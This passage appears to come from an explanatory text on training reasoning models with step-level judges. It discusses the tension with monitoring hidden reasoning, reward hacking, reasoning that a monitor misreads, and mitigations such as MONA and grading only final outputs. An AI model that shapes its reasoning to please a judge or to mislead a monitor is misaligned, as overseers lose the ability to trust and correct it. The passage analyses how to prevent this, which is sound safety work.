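Step supervision conflicts with monitoring hidden reasoning when the judge scores the same text that the monitor needs to read. Using a PRM to reward a reasoning model's private thinking goes against OpenAI's guideline. Avoiding policy gradients doesn't resolve this, because filtering solutions by their step scores before fine-tuning, or pairing better and worse steps for DPO, also trains the model towards reasoning that the judge scores highly.

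Farquhar and colleagues take a position between the two. They advise developers who train with a monitor-like reward not to let later rewards influence earlier steps, unless they can tolerate reasoning that the monitor misreads. They think the danger comes mainly from combining a reward on the reasoning with a reward for the outcome. OpenAI's guideline is simpler to follow, because it doesn't depend on the developer getting the approval right. None of these experiments compares MONA's approach with leaving the reasoning ungraded.

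The conflict is much smaller when the steps are part of what the user asked for. A student needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer, a reader of a factual answer may need its sources, and a proof consists of its steps. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) tested ten reasoning models on proofs, where one flawed inference can invalidate the whole argument. It found that the models often relied on premises that didn't exist, an error that checking only the final answer would have missed.

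A developer can reward the finished proof, as DeepSeek does with its proof verifier, and leave the thinking before it ungraded. The same network writes both, so training on the proof could still change the thinking, but the model is no longer rewarded for how its thinking looks. Similarly, an overseer can approve or reject an agent's proposed action without grading the reasoning behind it. Farquhar and colleagues also consider letting the agent explain its action first, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

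Developers can also use step judges without training on their scores. Using a PRM to choose among finished answers leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not change how the model reasons unless the developer then fine-tunes on the chosen answers. Developers can also use a judge during training to measure how many right answers come from sound steps. That measurement is more trustworthy if the judge's scores never enter the reward, because the model has not been trained to satisfy that judge.
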